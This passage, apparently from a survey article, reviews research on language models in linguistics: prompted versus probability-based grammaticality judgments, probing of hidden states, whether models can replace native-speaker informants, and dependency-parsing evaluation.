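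Hu and colleagues also questioned the scoring key. The anaphora items scored as ungrammatical used "themselves" as a singular pronoun, and one group of participants accepted them all. "Gary still perhaps drives to work" was also scored as ungrammatical, but 43% of participants accepted sentences of this kind. These participants seem to speak a slightly different English rather than to have made mistakes.

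Their third objection was that people and models had done different tasks. People pressed one of two keys, whereas the models answered freely and the researchers coded the replies. Hu and colleagues therefore gave the models the question that people had seen and told them to answer C for correct or N for not correct. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model except text-davinci-002. The two davinci models stayed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than the human participants, even by the original answer key.

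The original team answered in *Reply to Hu et al* (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024). They pointed out that fewer than half of the sentences in the new test came from the old one, and that the new test compared two sentences instead of judging each one alone. In their view, one can decide whether a sentence breaks a rule of grammar without comparing it to another. If probability reveals grammaticality, they argued, a cutoff should separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. The best possible cutoff in the new data classified only 60% of sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003, almost the same as the prompted scores.

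Leivada and colleagues also disputed how Hu and colleagues coded the prompted answers. For example, Hu and colleagues counted the reply "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct "C". No person would answer like that, but Leivada and colleagues don't say how many replies were like this or what the scores would be without them, so their objection casts doubt on the GPT-4 result but doesn't overturn it.

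Their point about the missing human data is stronger. Nobody had asked people to choose between the two sentences in each new pair, so the near-perfect scores had no direct human comparison. But syntacticians regularly argue from minimal pairs, so comparing two sentences is hardly a special allowance for models.

Both sets of results can be true of the davinci models, which ranked closely matched sentences well but answered questions about single sentences badly. The low prompted scores come from 2022 and early 2023 models, which GPT-4 had already surpassed on these items. The tendency to accept bad sentences has lasted longer, appearing again in 2026 on M-GATE's harder multilingual sentences.

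### Why answers and probabilities disagree

To answer a question about grammar, a model must interpret the question and the term "grammatically correct", apply that concept to the sentence and put the result into the required form. It needs none of these steps to assign the sentence a probability. A model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical" might have learned English syntax perfectly and still be unable to answer the question.

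Hu and Levy compared prompted answers with directly measured probabilities in six models, three from the Flan-T5 family and three from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 family. In the simplest of their four tasks, they gave a model the beginning of a sentence, such as "The keys to the cabinet", and measured the probability of the next word. They then put the same words in a prompt and asked which word was most likely to come next. The two sets of probabilities would have matched if prompting perfectly recovered a model's predictions, but they differed. The other three tasks were choosing the more plausible of two words, judging one sentence, and choosing between two sentences.

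In Hu and Levy's experiments, measuring probabilities directly nearly always gave better scores than prompting, with a few exceptions on the word tasks. The two methods agreed less as the task became less like word prediction and as the prompt put more text between the sentence and the answer. Prompting was more accurate when the prompt included both sentences of a minimal pair than when it included only one. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure on a prompt does not prove that it lacks the grammatical generalization.

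Hu and Levy suggest comparing the gap between a model's prompted answers and its sentence probabilities to the distinction between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. The linguist Roni Katzir rejects this comparison. He argues that more time often helps people recover from a slip but doesn't help a model, so the model's errors reflect its competence. This argument is less convincing now, because letting a model write out intermediate steps before it answers can correct some of its errors, as Hu and Levy already noted.

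The advice to prefer probabilities may not apply to the largest models. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. They used 670 pairs from BLiMP and 378 pairs from *Linguistic Inquiry* whose sentences differed by one word. Models below 70 billion parameters did better when measured by sentence probability than when prompted, but models of that size or larger did better when prompted.

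Most models were accurate by both methods, but Cohen's kappa between the two sets of answers was only about 0.25. If each method were right on 90 pairs out of 100, chance agreement would be 82%, and a kappa of 0.25 would correspond to actual agreement of 86.5%. The methods would then share only about three of their ten errors. The low kappa therefore means that the methods mostly go wrong on different sentences, not that either is inaccurate.

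Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers reflect its own probabilities or only general knowledge of English. If a model can access its own probabilities, its answers should predict them better than they predict those of a nearly identical model, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point. On the 294 pairs that caused some disagreement, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than one would expect from its similarity to the other models. A second experiment, on plain word prediction, gave the same result.

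When a model answers that a sentence is acceptable, the answer is therefore information about English, and often correct, but it isn't a direct report of the probabilities the model uses to generate text. The largest models may answer well partly because their training data includes a lot of writing about grammar, although the experiment did not test this.

### What the probability of a sentence can show

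The reply by Leivada and her co-authors left an awkward question. If a model knows which sentences are grammatical, why does no cutoff on probability separate them from the rest? The 2025 analysis by Hu and colleagues begins with how sentences come to be written. A writer has a message to express and usually expresses it grammatically, but occasionally makes an error. Let P(m) be the probability of the message and ε the small probability of an error. With some simplifying assumptions, a grammatical sentence is about as probable as its message:

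log P(good) ≈ log P(m)

Its ungrammatical partner requires the same message and an error as well:

log P(bad) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + c

Here c is roughly constant and accounts for the many forms an error can take. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the message's contribution and leaves only the penalty for the error, so comparing the sentences in a minimal pair can show what a model has learned about grammar.

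When two sentences are unrelated, the probabilities of their messages do not cancel. If one message has a probability of one in a million and errors occur once in a hundred times, its ungrammatical version has a probability of about one in a hundred million (ignoring c). A grammatical sentence whose message has a probability of one in a billion is ten times less probable than that. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people on Earth seldom write about several moons. These strings differ by only one letter, so two sentences can be spelled almost identically and still be poorly matched.

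Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The first was that the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair should be correlated, since both depend on the same message. They were, and the correlation was weaker when the sentences differed more in meaning.

The second prediction, that larger differences in probability go with larger differences in human ratings, also held in both languages. The correlation was weaker for less closely matched pairs in English, as expected, but it was not clearly weaker in Chinese.

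The third prediction was that probability would separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when they were not paired. The test used the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. A value of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. Neither GPT-2 nor the much larger Llama-3-70B exceeded 0.75 with any of the five measures tried, though dividing by length helped. The same models chose the right sentence in about 80% of minimal pairs.

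This answers part of the criticism. The probabilities of good and bad sentences would be expected to overlap even if a model had learned the grammar well, so the overlap can't show that it hasn't. But they would also overlap if the model had a poor grasp of grammar. And according to the analysis, a linguist cannot determine from string probability alone whether an isolated sentence is acceptable, a judgment speakers make routinely.

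The requirement that both sentences convey the same message also rules out some published contrasts. One example from the syntax literature pairs "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence" with an acceptable sentence about apples falling to a lower deck. A difference in probability between these two could come from their different words and meanings rather than their acceptability. Hu and colleagues dropped roughly the quarter of pairs whose wording differed most before they compared models with people.

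### Reading grammaticality from internal states

A model might distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences internally without the distinction showing clearly in its probabilities. As a model processes a sentence, each layer represents every word as a list of numbers, called a hidden state. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of the sentence from these numbers.

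Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained a probe to detect grammaticality without using linguists' judgments. They took 50,000 sentences from newspaper text and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five consecutive words. One damaged copy read "It was of you to make jolly up your mind to come." The probe learned to tell the originals from the damaged copies using the language model's hidden state at the end of each sentence. The researchers then tested the probe on sentences labeled by people.

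In six base models with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters, the probe separated good English sentences from bad ones better than mean log probability did. It did worse at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones when both were grammatical, so it was not simply detecting sentences that sounded odd. Its scores correlated only weakly or moderately with probability (0.09 to 0.47).

The probe carried over to languages that had played no part in its training. These are the AUC scores for Gemma-2-9B, the strongest of the four models tested in other languages:

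| Language | Mean log probability | Probe trained on English |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Dutch | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Italian | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Russian | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Japanese | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Chinese | 0.58 | 0.67 |

The improvement is substantial, but with a score of 0.83 the probe would still rank the bad sentence above the good one in about one in six randomly chosen pairs. On Dutch minimal pairs, the probe did slightly worse than probability, choosing correctly 84% of the time compared with 86%.

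Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models. They averaged the hidden states of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences separately, then took the difference between the two averages as a direction. The probe classifies a new sentence by whether its hidden state falls above or below a cutoff along that direction. They built the probe from sentences in the syntax literature and tested it on the 67 sets of sentence pairs in BLiMP.

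The probe succeeded on 13.4% of these sets in the smallest model, Pythia-14m, and on 94.0% in the largest, Qwen3-14B. To succeed, it only had to do significantly better than a probe trained on shuffled labels, by at least five percentage points. Even in the five models with the strongest signal, its accuracy in English averaged only about 67%.

The study's controls are its more valuable part. Li and Kim trained some probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that detected probability should then have failed, but accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model. Accuracy was only 1.1 points lower on average for implausible test sentences than for plausible ones. The signal appeared at the word where a sentence became ungrammatical, but not at the word before it.

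When Li and Kim used the probe to choose between the two sentences in a minimal pair, it did worse than probability by up to 13.4 points in small models and better by up to 6.9 points in larger ones. Some constructions were consistently easier to detect with the probe, and others with probability. Katzir wrote that the distinction between likelihood and grammaticality is "entirely foreign" to language models. The two probing studies make that claim very hard to defend, at least for the larger models. But they don't show that a model uses the distinction when it produces text, because a probe can find information that doesn't affect the model's output.

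### Sentences that are partly acceptable

To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers need to change that information and observe the effect. Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) did this in *Causal Drawbridges* for a construction whose acceptability varies by degree. In "I know what she smiled at", the word "what" belongs in the empty position, or gap, after "at". Syntacticians call a phrase an island if a word outside it can't be linked to a gap inside it in this way. Two verb phrases joined by "and" normally form an island, so "I know what she hates art and loves" sounds bad. Yet most people accept "I know what she looked down and saw".

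The human ratings came from an earlier study by Fergus and colleagues, in which 442 people used a seven-point scale to rate questions built on 46 such verb phrases. Boguraev and Mahowald could use 33 of those phrases. To measure how strongly a model predicted a gap, they compared its surprisal at a period, which leaves a gap, with its surprisal at a word such as "it", which fills the gap. They made this comparison after both "I know what she …" and "I know that she …".

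These invented surprisals show how the measure works. After "looked down and saw", "it" has a surprisal of 10 in the "what" version and 3 in the "that" version, while the period has 2 and 9. The score is (10 − 3) − (2 − 9), or 14. After "drank whiskey and played", which resists a gap, "it" has 8 and 3, while the period has 9 in both versions. The score is (8 − 3) − (9 − 9), or 5. Comparing each continuation with itself across the two versions cancels out how common it is in general.

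Across 25 models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters, these scores had correlations of 0.54 to 0.80 with the human ratings. That is impressive for such small models, and a yes-or-no prompt can't provide this kind of evidence. However, many of the more acceptable examples begin with a verb that takes no object, such as "looked down". A model sensitive only to this difference would also produce a positive correlation, and the two explanations are difficult to separate with 33 items. The comparison also matched human ratings of direct questions with model scores for embedded ones.

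In three of the models, the researchers then found a direction in the hidden states that controlled whether the model predicted a gap in simple sentences such as "I saw what she got". Shifting the hidden states along that direction also changed the model's predictions in the coordinated sentences, and the effect was stronger where the model more readily allowed a gap. The models therefore seem to use one general mechanism for these dependencies, and some verb phrases seem to block it more than others.

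The researchers also found that the models represent "and" differently when it connects related events and when it lists two things. They suggest testing this idea on people, which may be the study's most useful suggestion for syntacticians.

### Choosing a method

The choice between prompting and measuring probabilities often depends on access. Linguists can use probabilities and hidden states only if the model exposes them, and Song and colleagues noted in 2025 that most commercial models did not. Access can also disappear during a project. Two days before a conference accepted the paper by Hu and Levy, OpenAI stopped letting users of one of its GPT-3.5 models obtain the probability of arbitrary words. A linguist who needs reproducible results should keep a copy of an open model, such as one from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma or OLMo families. Base versions are safer for measuring probabilities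 because, as Wang and colleagues point out, instruction tuning changes a model's next-word predictions.

Prompting is usually the only option with a closed model. Asking the model which of two sentences is more probable does not substitute for measuring their probabilities, since the models that Song and her co-authors tested had no special access to their own probabilities. Researchers should include plenty of clearly unacceptable sentences in the prompts and report accuracy separately for acceptable and unacceptable sentences, so that a bias towards "yes" is visible.

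With an open model, sentence probabilities work well for comparing tightly matched pairs, especially in models below about 70 billion parameters, and they give a graded measure. They work poorly for isolated sentences or loosely matched examples, where prompting a large model for a judgment is better. Probes need more technical work and are not yet accurate enough to label individual sentences.

Using both prompts and sentence probabilities to test a minimal pair is worthwhile. The two methods mostly make errors on different pairs, so a preference found by both is probably more reliable than a preference found by only one, though these studies did not measure how much more reliable. The pairs on which the methods disagree are the ones to show to native speakers first.

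## Whether model judgments can stand in for native speakers

Recruiting native speakers takes time and money, which is a reason to have a model answer in their place. The model would then be acting as an informant rather than an annotator. An annotator applies categories that a linguist has defined, so if she labels a verb as a noun, the linguist can point to the definition and correct her. An informant is a speaker whose reactions are themselves the data. If she can't understand "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt", nobody can correct her, because her failure to understand it is one of the facts a theory has to explain.

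High accuracy is a good reason to use a model as an annotator, but it doesn't show that the model could replace informants. To replace them, the model would have to react as speakers do, including hesitating and making mistakes on the same sentences. An annotator is also easier to check, because a linguist can test it on a few hundred expert-labeled items and let it label the rest. To test a substitute for informants, she has to collect the speakers' reactions that the model was meant to make unnecessary, and a good match on one construction may not carry over to the next.

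### Rerunning experiments without the participants

*Are Large Language Models the Future Crowd Workers of Linguistics?* (Ferrazzo, 2025) repeated two published experiments with GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, in place of the human participants. The prompt assigned the model a native language and included the original instructions. Ferrazzo ran the model once for each original participant, repeated the procedure, and averaged the results. One run took a little over a minute, while a person needed 20 minutes or more.

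The first experiment, by Cruz, concerned bilinguals who mix Spanish and English. To complete "Ya estamos en ___ plane" ("We are already in the plane"), they must choose between the masculine "el" and the feminine "la", although "plane" has no gender in English. Cruz asked 34 bilinguals to do this for 80 English nouns and counted how often they followed the gender of the Spanish translation. These are the results for nouns that denote things:

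| Spanish translation of the noun | Bilinguals | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine ("techo", roof; "lápiz", pencil) | 89% | 96% |
| Feminine, with a typically feminine ending ("frontera", border) | 55% | 88% |
| Feminine, without such an ending ("miel", honey) | 70% | 73% |

Ferrazzo concludes that the model aligns well with the participants, and both do follow the translation more often when it is masculine. Among feminine translations, however, the bilinguals followed the translation less often when it had a feminine ending, while the model followed it more often. A linguist who had run only the model would have reported that feminine endings help speakers assign gender. Ferrazzo's discussion does say that they help, "especially for LLMs", but the bilinguals' results do not support that conclusion. There were only ten nouns in each feminine group, so the difference among the bilinguals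 may partly reflect the particular nouns.

Ferrazzo also writes that the model outperformed the participants. That description suits an annotator, but a bilingual who says "el border" hasn't made a mistake. Bilinguals tend to use the masculine by default for English nouns that denote things, so a model that does so less often is a worse informant.

The second experiment, by Lombard, Huyghe and Gygax, tested how French speakers notice new words. The 68 participants read 80 sentences with a neologism each and 40 without one, and clicked on any new word they found. Some neologisms were new forms, such as "maigrimanger" for eating little, and others were old words with new meanings, such as "jardiner" ("to garden") for pondering. The researchers expected people to notice new forms more easily than new meanings, and irregular formations more easily than regular ones.

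People found 91% of the neologisms and GPT-4o-mini found 98.5%. Half of the model's few errors came from one word, "velours" ("velvet"), and without it the types of neologism no longer differed. A researcher relying on these results would reject the hypothesis that the experiment was designed to test. Ferrazzo acknowledges that the model often neutralized or even reversed the differences found in the human data, so its high accuracy is a limitation in a study of how people recognize new words. The original researchers had also analyzed reaction times, but a model's response time depends on things like hardware and can't be compared with a person's.

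The model was right on only 77% of the sentences without neologisms, so some of its success on the sentences with them may come from a tendency to over-report new words. Telling it to pay attention raised its accuracy on the sentences without neologisms by six points. Adding two worked examples with written-out reasoning raised that accuracy to 99% and lowered detection of real neologisms to 94%, which is closer to the human figure.

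This improvement is less useful than it looks, because Ferrazzo already had the human results and could see which prompt came closest to them. Researchers who replace participants with a model don't have those results. Ferrazzo's procedure lets them try different wordings on one simulated informant "until the expected model's output is matched", which makes it easy to keep whichever prompt confirms the hypothesis. GPT-4o-mini is also an old model. A stronger one would probably make fewer mistakes on the sentences without neologisms, but there is no reason to expect it to miss the neologisms that people miss.

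### Two readings of one sentence

Informants also report what a sentence can mean. "Every student read a book" can mean that each student read a book, which may differ from student to student, or that there is one particular book that all the students read. Semanticists call this a difference in scope. The first meaning is the surface scope reading, because "every" takes priority over "a" and also comes first in the sentence. The second is the inverse scope reading. In "A student read every book", the surface reading is that a single student read them all, and the inverse reading allows a different student for each book.

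English permits both readings, though speakers generally find the surface one easier. The standard view is that Mandarin Chinese permits only the surface reading, but several experiments suggest that its speakers can sometimes get the other. A model that stands in for native speakers should reproduce both the preference for the surface reading and the difference between the two languages.

Fang, Li and Cong (2025), in *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*, tested this with 60 sentences in each language, half beginning with "every" and half with "a". They paired each sentence with two short stories, one for each reading, and measured the sentence's surprisal after each one. If "A child climbed every tree" was less surprising after a story about several children in different trees, they counted that as a preference for the inverse reading. The seven models were small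 or old, from DistilGPT2 to 7-billion-parameter Llama models, and included two versions of BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. The human data came from Fang's earlier experiment, in which native speakers and learners of both languages rated similar sentences after stories.

The table gives the average surprisals for two of the models (lower means more expected).

| Model and language | "every … a", surface | "every … a", inverse | "a … every", surface | "a … every", inverse |
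|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-trained Llama, English | 3.1 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| English-trained Llama, Chinese | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| BERT-large, English | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| BERT-large, Chinese | 4.0 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 4.0 |

People preferred the surface reading for both word orders. Most of the models also preferred it for "every … a", but for "a … every", all the models with a statistically clear preference favored the inverse reading.

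The failure is on the more important quantifier order, the one in "A child climbed every tree." If a different child climbed each tree, the surface reading, that one child climbed them all, is false, so anyone who accepts the sentence must have the inverse reading. "Every child climbed a tree" is a weaker test. Its inverse reading is that all the children climbed the same tree, and if they did, it is also true that each child climbed some tree. A person who has only the surface reading will therefore still accept the sentence.

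Fang and colleagues conclude that the BERT models reproduce the human difference between English and Chinese, because the surprisal of the inverse reading was lower in English. But as the table shows for BERT-large, the surprisal of the surface reading was also much lower in English. The Chinese sentences were just harder for BERT-large to predict. Within Chinese, its surprisal was lower for the inverse reading, which Chinese is supposed to forbid. Another problem is that the surface story for "Every child climbed a tree" already contains that sentence, and repetition alone can make a sentence more predictable to a model.

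Fang and colleagues also calculated a score for how similar the distribution of a model's responses was to the human one. Most comparisons scored above 0.7, and the GPT and Llama models scored higher than BERT, even though most of them showed no sign of the difference between the languages. A model can therefore score well overall and still miss the contrast a semanticist would want to study. In Chinese, the models' responses were more like those of English speakers learning the language than those of native speakers. Training a model mainly on Chinese did not significantly change this.

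DeepSeek-R1, a newer reasoning model from 2025, did better when Fang and colleagues asked it to state the probability that the sentence would come next. It favored the surface reading in 96.7% of the Chinese cases and over 73% of the English ones, matching the direction of the difference between human speakers of the two languages. This check was exploratory, and it relied on probabilities the model stated rather than probabilities measured from the model directly. Fang and colleagues suggest asking for ratings on a seven-point scale, since surprisal can show which reading is more likely but not whether a language permits the other one.

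### "Someone laughed the man"

The best evidence for models as informants comes from English verbs. English speakers say both "The ball rolled" and "Someone rolled the ball". They also say "The man laughed", but they use "Someone made the man laugh" rather than "Someone laughed the man". Their judgments come in degrees. For example, they rate "The magician's spell vanished Lisa" above "The magician vanished Lisa".

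In *Large language models are better than theoretical linguists at theoretical linguistics*, Ambridge and Blything (2024) compared human and model ratings of sentences such as "Someone barked the dog" and "Someone made the dog bark". The human ratings came from 48 students at the University of Liverpool, and the model was text-davinci-002, which had done badly on Dentella and colleagues' yes-or-no questions. After some practice items, the model was given both versions of a sentence and rated one of them on a five-point scale as a description of the event. For each verb, Ambridge and Blything then subtracted one rating from the other, which removes any general tendency to give, say, rare verbs low ratings.

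The resulting preferences correlated with the students' at 0.92. The separate ratings correlated at 0.90 for the "laughed the man" type and 0.84 for the "made the man laugh" type. The width of the confidence intervals implies a sample of about 60 verbs.

The model had evidently picked up some of the finer differences between verbs, as well as which construction each one favours. The correlation of 0.92 doesn't show this by itself, because a fairly crude ability can produce one about that high. Suppose half the verbs lean towards one construction by 2 points on average and the other half lean the other way by 2 points, with a standard deviation of 1 point inside each half. Sorting the verbs into the right halves would then be enough for a correlation of 0.89 with the ratings. But Ambridge and Blything also report a Kendall's tau of 0.80. Tau depends only on the order of the verbs, so this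 means that the model and the students ranked about nine out of ten pairs the same way. Correct sorting with a random order inside each half would give a tau of only about 0.5.

Ambridge and Blything then ask how well linguists' theories do. In many theories, the entry for "laugh" in a speaker's mental dictionary says that the verb takes no object. This explains why "Someone laughed the man" is bad but not how bad it is compared with similar sentences. Construction grammar, which treats sentence patterns as stored pairings of form and meaning, goes further. According to its principle of statistical preemption, learners who keep hearing "made the man laugh" where "laughed the man" would have served come to avoid the second. A simple estimate of the pressure on a verb is

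preemption = uses with "make" ÷ (uses with "make" + transitive uses).

If a corpus contains 95 examples like "made him laugh" and 5 transitive ones, the proportion of "made" examples is 0.95. But someone first has to decide which uses count as transitive. "She laughed him out of town" has an object but doesn't mean that she made him laugh, and "drop" takes objects in "drop the ball", "drop the price" and "drop a hint". Ambridge and Blything argue that the theory doesn't settle such questions, so researchers have to settle them by hand before they can predict anything, and that language models, by contrast, "just work".

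On this basis they conclude that large language models are the leading theory of how people learn and represent these verbs, though an imperfect one. But they give no correlation for any rival theory on the same verbs, so the comparison is lopsided. By their account, Ambridge's earlier and much simpler computational models had also correlated well with human judgments. The language model also needed practice items and a carefully worded prompt.

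They also tested three invented verbs, defined as laughing, falling or disappearing in a particular way. OpenAI had withdrawn text-davinci-002 by then, so they used the less capable davinci-002 and measured surprisal. On a scale from 0 to 100, its preference for the version with "made", which is correct for all three verbs, was 75.49, 75.64 and 75.47. But they tested no invented verb that should allow the other pattern, such as one for a way of rolling, and a model biased toward "made" regardless of the verb would also have produced three nearly identical scores.

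Their most radical suggestion, made in a footnote, is that model judgments may soon become the gold standard, with human ratings treated as subject to error. They say it is not clear why the ratings of 48 students should count for more than "the distilled wisdom of millions of English speakers". But the evidence for the model's ratings is their correlation of 0.92 with the students' ratings, which supports the model only if the students are the standard. The footnote also conflicts with the claim that the model is a theory, because a theory's predictions have to be compared with what speakers do, and a theory can't supply the data for its own test. The same limit applies to the models discussed in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (Piantadosi 2024), which argues that they implement genuine theories of language and undermine strong claims that language is innate.

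### Whether a good predictor is a theory

Danny Fox and Roni Katzir replied in the same issue of *Theoretical Linguistics*. For a model's impressive performance to be relevant, they wrote, it has to "bear on theory selection" (quoted in Ginsburg 2025). They held that models fail this test because the best theories of human language distinguish competence from performance and correctness from likelihood, and models make neither distinction.

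Katzir (2026), in *Linguistics, LLMs, and the inference to the best explanation*, illustrates the second distinction with four strings. "Kim danced" is correct and probable, and "The a dog saw" is neither. "The lettuce the cabbage saw absconded" is correct but very improbable, while "The key to the cabinets were missing" is incorrect but resembles things people often say. Speakers who produce the last one can still recognize it as a slip. Katzir holds that models have only probabilities, that they show no human-like difficulty with nested clauses, and that their errors reflect their knowledge of the language.

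Parts of this are out of date, given the results of the probing studies and the davinci models' trouble with nested clauses. But the distinction between competence and performance still raises a serious difficulty for using models as informants. When speakers reject a sentence with three nested clauses, a linguist can attribute the rejection to memory limits, because psychologists have independent evidence of those limits. Linguists have no comparable account of a model's limits, so they can't tell whether its rejection of a sentence reflects its grammar or something else.

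Katzir's other main argument concerns simplicity. On his view, science looks for the hypothesis H that minimizes

|H| + |D : H|,

where |H| is the length of the hypothesis and |D : H| is the length of the data D when one describes them with its help. Take the strings "abcd", "abbcdd" and "aaabcccd". A bare list of them fits perfectly but grows with every new string. The rule that there are as many c's as a's and as many d's as b's is short, however many strings there are. Katzir argues that language models are trained to reduce only the second term, and he shows ChatGPT failing on this puzzle. One failure by one version of ChatGPT proves little. The point about training is more general, and it explains how a system could predict judgments well without containing anything a linguist would accept as an explanation.

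Müller (2025), in *Large Language Models*, rejects both sides' arguments. He thinks Fox and Katzir's argument would also exclude some versions of construction grammar, which are theories even though they don't distinguish competence from performance. If models contained a theory that lacked such distinctions, it would be a wrong theory. But he thinks they contain no theory, because a theory makes statements that explain why a sentence is bad, whereas a trained network may only reject it. Ambridge and Blything had answered that every detail of a model is in its code. Müller replies that the code describes how the network learns, and that nobody can tell from it what the trained network does.

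He then imagines a perfect replica of someone's brain. It could do everything the 48 Liverpool students did, but it would still be a feat of engineering and not a theory of language. This seems right, but the replica would be an ideal informant even though it would be useless as a theory. The debate tends to confuse these two roles. Whether a model can stand in for speakers depends on how closely its reactions match theirs, and one can investigate that without deciding whether the model is a theory. Müller himself recommends, also in a footnote, treating models as subjects that never tire and need no ethics approval, and checking the resulting theories against real people.

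### What models can show without replacing anyone

Several linguists who think models matter to their field don't propose replacing speakers with them. In *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025), Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald call it short-sighted to replace linguistic theory with neural networks, since that would throw away what linguists have learned about the structure of language. In a lecture, Futrell (2026) described models as comparative systems, which share some properties with people and lack others. He compared this to vision research, where artificial networks helped to explain why visual systems detect edges, although they don't capture everything about human sight. On this approach, a disagreement between a model and speakers is itself a result, and finding it requires judgments from both.

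Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, is more favorable to the models but gives less weight to judgments. His five-year-old uses language very well but can't explain what makes a sentence ungrammatical. Lupyan thinks that using language is what counts, and that models plainly do. He reports that base models seem unable to judge grammaticality when asked, and that the ability to separate grammar from meaning appears after fine-tuning on even a small set of instructions that includes no grammaticality judgments. If these preliminary results hold up, a prompted judgment depends partly on what a company did to the model after its main training, and two versions of one model could judge the same sentence differently.

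Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, explain what a model can establish even when it differs from people. They distinguish an explanation of how something actually happens from one of how it could happen. Their example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of counters move around a grid until about a third of their neighbors are of their own kind. The counters end up segregated. This result undermines the belief that segregation requires strong prejudice, though it doesn't explain the history of any real city.

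Linguists sometimes argue that children could not learn a pattern without innate knowledge specific to language. A model that learns the pattern without such knowledge is a counterexample. Mansfield and Wilcox (2024), in *Looking forward*, mention islands, which are phrases that can't contain a gap linked to a question word outside them. "I know who the journalist said their source spoke to last week" is fine, but "I know who the journalist that disliked asked the rude question" is not. Models learn many of the English island effects, presumably without seeing violations in their training data. Researchers can also remove chosen sentences from a model's training data and test what it still learns, an experiment that would be unethical with a child.

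How much such a result proves depends on the training data. If a model was trained on thousands of times more text than a child hears, its success shows only that the pattern can be learned from that much text, which is too weak a conclusion to settle the dispute about innateness. Suzuki and Sugawara argue that to explain how people learn and use language, a model would have to receive the same kind of input as people, broadly predict human behavior, and resemble the brain's processing at some suitable level of abstraction. They find that current models fall short of these requirements.

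In this kind of research, the model's judgments are data about what the model has learned, and it doesn't matter if the model differs from people in other respects. The researcher still needs human judgments to know what there was to learn. Linguists have been collecting these for decades on syntactic islands in English, but they have few or none for many small languages, which also have the least text to train a model on. Futrell and Mahowald note that models are most successful in English and other languages with vast amounts of text online, which are the languages whose speakers are easiest to ask.

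## Parsing sentences into dependency and phrase-structure trees

Parsing a sentence, or assigning it a syntactic structure, is work for an annotator rather than an informant, because ordinary speakers have no opinion on questions such as which word depends on the other in "in Asia". Linguists settle these questions in a treebank's guidelines, which an annotator has to know as well as the language. The standard scores count a model's tree as wrong whether the model misinterpreted the sentence or interpreted it correctly but followed different guidelines.

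### One sentence, three trees

A phrase-structure tree divides a sentence into phrases and those phrases into smaller ones. Bai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Constituency Parsing using LLMs*, use "Singapore is located in Asia" as an example. This is its tree in the style of the Penn Treebank, a large collection of annotated English news text, without the tags for individual words:

(S (NP Singapore) (VP is (VP located (PP in (NP Asia)))))

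S stands for sentence, NP for noun phrase, VP for verb phrase and PP for prepositional phrase. The phrase "in Asia" is inside "located in Asia", which is inside "is located in Asia".

A dependency tree links words directly to each other. Each word except the root depends on another word, called its head. A label names the relation between the two. Universal Dependencies (UD), a scheme that covers 186 languages, generally treats content words as heads. Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) instead treats function words, such as auxiliaries and prepositions, as heads.

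| Word | Head in UD | Label in UD | Head in SUD | Label in SUD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | located | nsubj:pass (passive subject) | is | subj (subject) |
| is | located | aux:pass (passive auxiliary) | none | root |
| located | none | root | is | comp:aux (complement of an auxiliary) |
| in | Asia | case (case marker) | located | comp:obl (oblique complement) |
| Asia | located | obl (oblique) | in | comp:obj (object) |

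Neither the UD nor the SUD analysis is more correct, and a program can convert one into the other by fixed rules. But no word has the same head in both, so every head in a flawless SUD tree would count as an error against a UD gold standard.

Even what counts as a word depends on the annotation guidelines. In *AfriSUD*, a set of SUD treebanks for nine African languages (Buzaaba, Dione and colleagues, 2026), the Efik team split the verb "emetem" ("you had cooked it") into a pronoun, a tense marker and a root, while the isiXhosa team kept similarly complex verbs whole.

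Automatic parsers usually leave out the empty positions and moved phrases in generative syntax trees, so the scores below don't measure how well a model would draw them.

### Attachment scores

Researchers score dependency trees word by word:

unlabelled attachment score (UAS) = words with the correct head ÷ all words

labelled attachment score (LAS) = words with the correct head and the correct label ÷ all words

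Suppose a model produces the UD tree above with two mistakes. It attaches "Asia" to "Singapore" instead of "located", and it labels "Singapore" as an object. Four of the five words have the correct head, so UAS is 80%. Only three words have both the correct head and the correct label, so LAS is 60%.

Scoring choices can shift the result by several points. In *POS-Signature Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Dependency Parsing*, Afridi, Ali and Passarotti (2026) leave out punctuation and require the whole label to match, so "nsubj" in place of "nsubj:pass" counts as an error. Other scorers ignore the part after the colon.

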